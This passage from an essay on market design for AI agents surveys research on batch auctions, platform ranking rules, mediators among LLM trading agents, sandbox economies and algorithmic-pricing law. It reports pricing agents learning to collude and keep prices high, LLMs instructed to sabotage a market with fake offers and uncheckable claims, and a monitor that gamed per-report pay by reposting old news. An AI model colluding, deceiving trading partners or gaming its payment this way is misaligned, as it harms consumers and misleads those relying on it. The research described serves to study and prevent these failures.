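∇ is the gradient with respect to A<sub>i</sub>, η sets the size of each step, and ε is a small constant. The first term comes from an upper limit on the price of anarchy over the next small step of learning. While the agent's mixed loss is falling fast enough, this term is zero and the shares stay as they are. When the loss rises, the agent changes its shares in the direction that would slow the rise. The last term measures how far the shares are from complete selfishness, e<sub>i</sub>, and ν sets how strongly it pulls them back. An agent that can't calculate the gradient tries a random change for a while and moves the opposite way if its loss goes up.

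In the traffic example, ordinary learners settled on 80 minutes, while D3C agents came close to the best possible average of 65. Gemp and colleagues also tested a game in which five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents that maximised the group's total reward always ended up with three eating and two cleaning. D3C agents took turns, and all five earned something.

This works less well for agents with separate owners, because the agents must report their losses to one another and an owner could gain by having its agent exaggerate. Because of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, Gemp and colleagues don't claim to meet every condition for an ideal mechanism. They guarantee only that the total loss stays the same, and they aim to meet the other conditions approximately.

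The method also leaves out anyone who takes no part in the mixing. If two sellers give each other's profits the same weight as their own, they will charge the monopoly price. A designer who wants to protect buyers has to include the buyers' losses in the mixing too.

### Trading in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so being first is worth money. Suppose a market maker offers a share at 100, and news raises its value to 100.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms race to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker loses the race nine times out of ten. Each firm then has a reason to buy faster equipment, and the market maker charges ordinary investors more to cover its losses.

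*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and trading them all at one price. The market maker then usually has time to cancel its outdated offer. If it doesn't, the nine firms trying to buy must outbid one another, which pushes the price up to about 100.10 and leaves no profit from speed.

The disadvantage of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. Aldridge reports that when Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price accuracy improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, but hardly at all for large ones. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Taiwan had reduced the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 by 2014. That is still 50 times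 as long as a tenth of a second, so its experience is weak evidence against very short batches.

European regulators found that 99.9% of orders in the periodic auctions they reviewed took their prices from other markets. If every exchange traded this way, there would be no outside price to copy.

### Showing shoppers the cheapest sellers

An online marketplace can influence prices by choosing which sellers its customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) first considers a rule that shows only the cheapest sellers. If sellers compete, most or all of those shown charge no more than cost. Customers have less variety but still gain overall if they can see more than about 37% of the products.

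If sellers collude, they can all charge the same high price and let the platform choose among them at random, so each gets its share of the profits over time. The rule lowers prices a little, but not enough to make up for the lost variety, so customers are worse off.

The researchers therefore designed a rule that also depends on past prices. A seller that cuts its price keeps its extra visibility in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose three sellers with unit costs of 4 share the monopoly profit of 12 from the earlier example, so each earns 4 a round. The margin is 1 and the platform shows one seller. If a seller cuts its price from 8 to 5, all five buyers buy from it, and it earns 5 a round. Rivals could replace it only by charging less than 4, which would lose them money, so leaving the cartel is now more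 profitable than staying, however patient the sellers are.

Q-learners responded as this argument suggests. The simple rule raised consumers' gains by more than 35% in some experiments and reduced them in others. The rule based on past prices sometimes raised consumers' gains by more than 75%. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) explain that such rules make it harder for algorithms to take turns serving customers. The tests covered only Q-learners, and language models may find other ways to share a market.

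A platform won't necessarily want the lowest price. In the example, a 10% commission brings in 2.4 a round at a price of 8, 2.5 at a price of 5 and 2.0 at a price of 4. With a fixed fee for each sale, the platform would earn more at 5 than at 8, but no more at 4 than at 5.

### Mediators, contracts and punishments

Agents may also cheat after agreeing to a trade. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways of preventing this among 18 agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods. Producing a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. Agents swapped goods without money, and an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

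Each market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added programs that always cheated, until these programs made up 16 of the 34 participants. The table shows the average total utility of the honest agents.

| Rule | How it works | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the trade if both sides ask it to | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents cut links to cheats and request new ones | 1,352 |
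| Regulator | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only send messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Breaking a signed contract costs 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Courts | A complaint costs 1, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Four of the seven formal rules did worse than messages alone. Contracts slowed trading to 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under messages alone. Agents saw the penalty as a risk and broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Private punishment failed because each agent preferred to let others pay for it. Mediation was free, took one step and made cheating impossible when both sides used it.

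Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market. The most effective attack combined tempting fake offers with messages that cited real trades and made claims about motives that nobody could check. It reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%. But an earlier attack had raised utility by 14%. The researchers suggest that those saboteurs provided extra trade, but they ran each condition only once, so chance could also explain the increase, as well as the smaller differences in the table.

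The ranking also depends on the objective. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under the regulator. If the objective is utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the two nearly tie, with mediation scoring 1,212 and the regulator 1,200.

### Designing several rules at once

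Chen and colleagues tested whether choosing a market's rules jointly helps, and wrote down their predictions before running the simulation. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released by day 12. A sponsor had a budget of 400 to spend on monitoring the news, running a market maker and reviewing how contracts should settle. The sponsor could also choose between continuous and batch trading. Ten people traded through strong agents and ten through weak ones, while ten slow traders acted on private information alone.

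Chen and colleagues measured forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. J was the total reduction in this score, minus 0.5 for each contract that settled wrongly. If a price rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the event happens, the score falls from 0.25 to 0.01, an improvement of 0.24. The 0.5 penalty for a wrong settlement cancels about two such improvements.

In the comparison design, each part of the market had its own goal. The monitor maximised the number of reports, the market maker limited its losses, the reviewer prepared for the worst case and the exchange maximised trading volume. Choosing all the rules to maximise J, with the same budget, raised J from 2.62 to 4.69 on average and did better in 37 of 40 worlds. The slow traders' average profit had to be at least −2, the floor in the formula.

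Most of this gain depended on batch trading. With continuous trading, J was 2.53, slightly below the comparison design's score. The advantage of joint design therefore depends largely on the assumption, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that an exchange pursuing its own goal would choose continuous trading.

How the monitor earned money also mattered. When it earned money for each report, it reposted old news, and reviewers wasted effort on the copies. Wrong settlements rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. Paying only for new evidence raised J by just 0.09, from 2.62 to 2.71, although the drop in wrong settlements should have added about 0.7 by itself. The improvement in the forecasts must therefore have shrunk.

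Several predictions failed or held only in part:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Joint design helps more when evidence matters more for settlement | The gain from choosing monitoring and review together fell from 3.0 to −0.3 |
| Payment per report leads to copied reports | It did, largely because of how the simulation worked |
| Batch trading protects slow traders | Their average result rose from −3.4 to +9.2, but not when Claude models read the news |
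| People with weaker agents lose without noticing | They lost, but by 0.85 to 1.39 standard deviations of individual profit, which they might well notice |

How much each part of the market contributed to the shortfall from an ideal market depended on the order in which the parts were improved. Perfect liquidity added 0.37 to J if it came first, but nothing if it came last. A designer who tests one part at a time could therefore spend money on the wrong one.

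In six further worlds, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read news items and estimated probabilities. Batch trading raised J in all six, by 1.09 on average, but lowered the slow traders' profit by 0.83. The models' estimates were more moderate than the simple agents', so the models didn't trade far ahead of the slow traders, who therefore had little need for the protection of batch trading.

When the monitor was paid only for new evidence, people represented by Sonnet made 12.5 more units of simulated profit per episode than those represented by Haiku. When it was paid per report, the difference was 2.9 and could have been due to chance. Chen and colleagues had assumed that weaker agents would count copied reports twice, but the copies hardly affected Haiku's accuracy, so they don't know why the difference shrank.

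Chen and colleagues collected the Claude models' estimates once and replayed them under every set of rules. The models couldn't adapt to the rules, so this is a weak test of π\*. The researchers also didn't test whether averaging the forecasts would work as well as the market.

### Separate economies and formal rules

Tomašev and colleagues propose a more ambitious change, in which agents would trade in a "sandbox economy" with its own currency. Limits on exchanging this currency for ordinary money would help stop a crash among agents from spreading to the ordinary economy. The sandbox would need some exchange with that economy to be useful to people. No single company or government could decide how much to allow, so Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to end up trading in the ordinary economy unless many parties coordinate.

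Each user in the sandbox could receive the same amount of currency to spend on shared resources such as computing time. Rich users could then no longer win just by having more money. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considers a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Better agents could still bid more skilfully, though, and people without agents would be left out. The sandbox would also have to check that each account belongs to a different person, or one user could collect several allowances.

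In a mission economy, the designer would pay agents in this currency for progress towards a public goal. Tomašev and colleagues concede that missions carried out by people have often disappointed. Critics say that governments oversimplify the goal, choose favoured industries in advance and overlook damage to other goals. Giving the work to agents would not remove these problems, and nobody has tested a mission economy at scale.

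In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) focus on the part of an exchange that accepts, ranks and matches orders. They want designers to describe it in mathematical logic, so that designers can prove what it will do instead of only simulating it. For example, designers could prove that the exchange never leaves a buyer offering 10 and a seller asking 9 both unmatched, or that trades always follow the priority rules.

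Such proofs cover every possible sequence of orders, including ones that no simulation has tried. But they can't show that a market will have enough liquidity or that agents won't collude, because these outcomes also depend on what the agents learn. Inverso and colleagues make this distinction in their proposal, which includes no experiments. Their approach is most useful for finding loopholes before agents do.

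### What competition law reaches

Governments can also change the rules by banning some pricing methods. California amended its main competition law, effective 1 January 2026, to cover "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines as those that have at least two users and use competitors' data. The amendments apply whether the data is public or private, but they don't affect a firm's own pricing software, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

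California's Cartwright Act bars firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says that coercion is a new basis for liability and that plaintiffs in all conspiracy cases under the Act now need to allege less to avoid an early dismissal. But Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal.

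Two sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high therefore appear to fall outside the new rules. The law better suits cases where competitors share a supplier. In June 2026, California consumers filed a proposed class action alleging that petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP used an AI pricing tool to inflate prices illegally, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026).

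New York State's law is narrower than California's because it covers only rented homes, as Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763*. New York City's proposed Power Act would instead let people sue over unfair or abusive business practices, including some uses of pricing technology. Plaintiffs might then not have to prove an agreement, but Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* reports that lawyers are unsure whether the act will pass.

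EU law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, but firms may adapt independently to what their rivals do. Even if the law covered high prices set without an agreement, punishing them would be difficult because a court would have to decide what the competitive price should have been. A platform can discourage collusion through its ranking rules without proving that anyone colluded.

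### Who chooses the objective?

Traders can read a fixed rule before they use it, but a learned rule may be hard to understand or predict. Agents may also manipulate how it changes. If an exchange sets next month's fees from this month's trading, a large trader could accept small losses now to get lower fees later. Chen and colleagues suggest training rules in advance, leaving them unchanged while a contract runs, and updating them only on a public schedule. If a learned rule no longer helps under these limits, they would keep the fixed rule.

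A more transparent rule can still steer agents towards a poor objective. Training in *Agent Bazaar* raised a stability score that firms could also have raised by overcharging customers. In the Claude runs, J rose even though slow traders earned less, because J did not include their profits. The floor in the formula should limit such losses, but someone has to choose its level.

Current earnings may be a poor floor. In the earlier example with two colluding sellers, competition would raise total welfare but cost the sellers 12. A floor based on current earnings would block this change unless the buyers paid the sellers 12 to give up their cartel. A floor based on competitive earnings would allow the change without compensation.

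The market's designer may also have a stake in the outcome. An operator that trades in its own prediction market could profit from settling contracts wrongly, so Chen and colleagues want independent people to decide disputed outcomes, even when a single system would be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues would have a democratic process choose the mission. That process would also have to decide whose losses are acceptable, since agents bidding for the resulting rewards have no reason to raise the issue.
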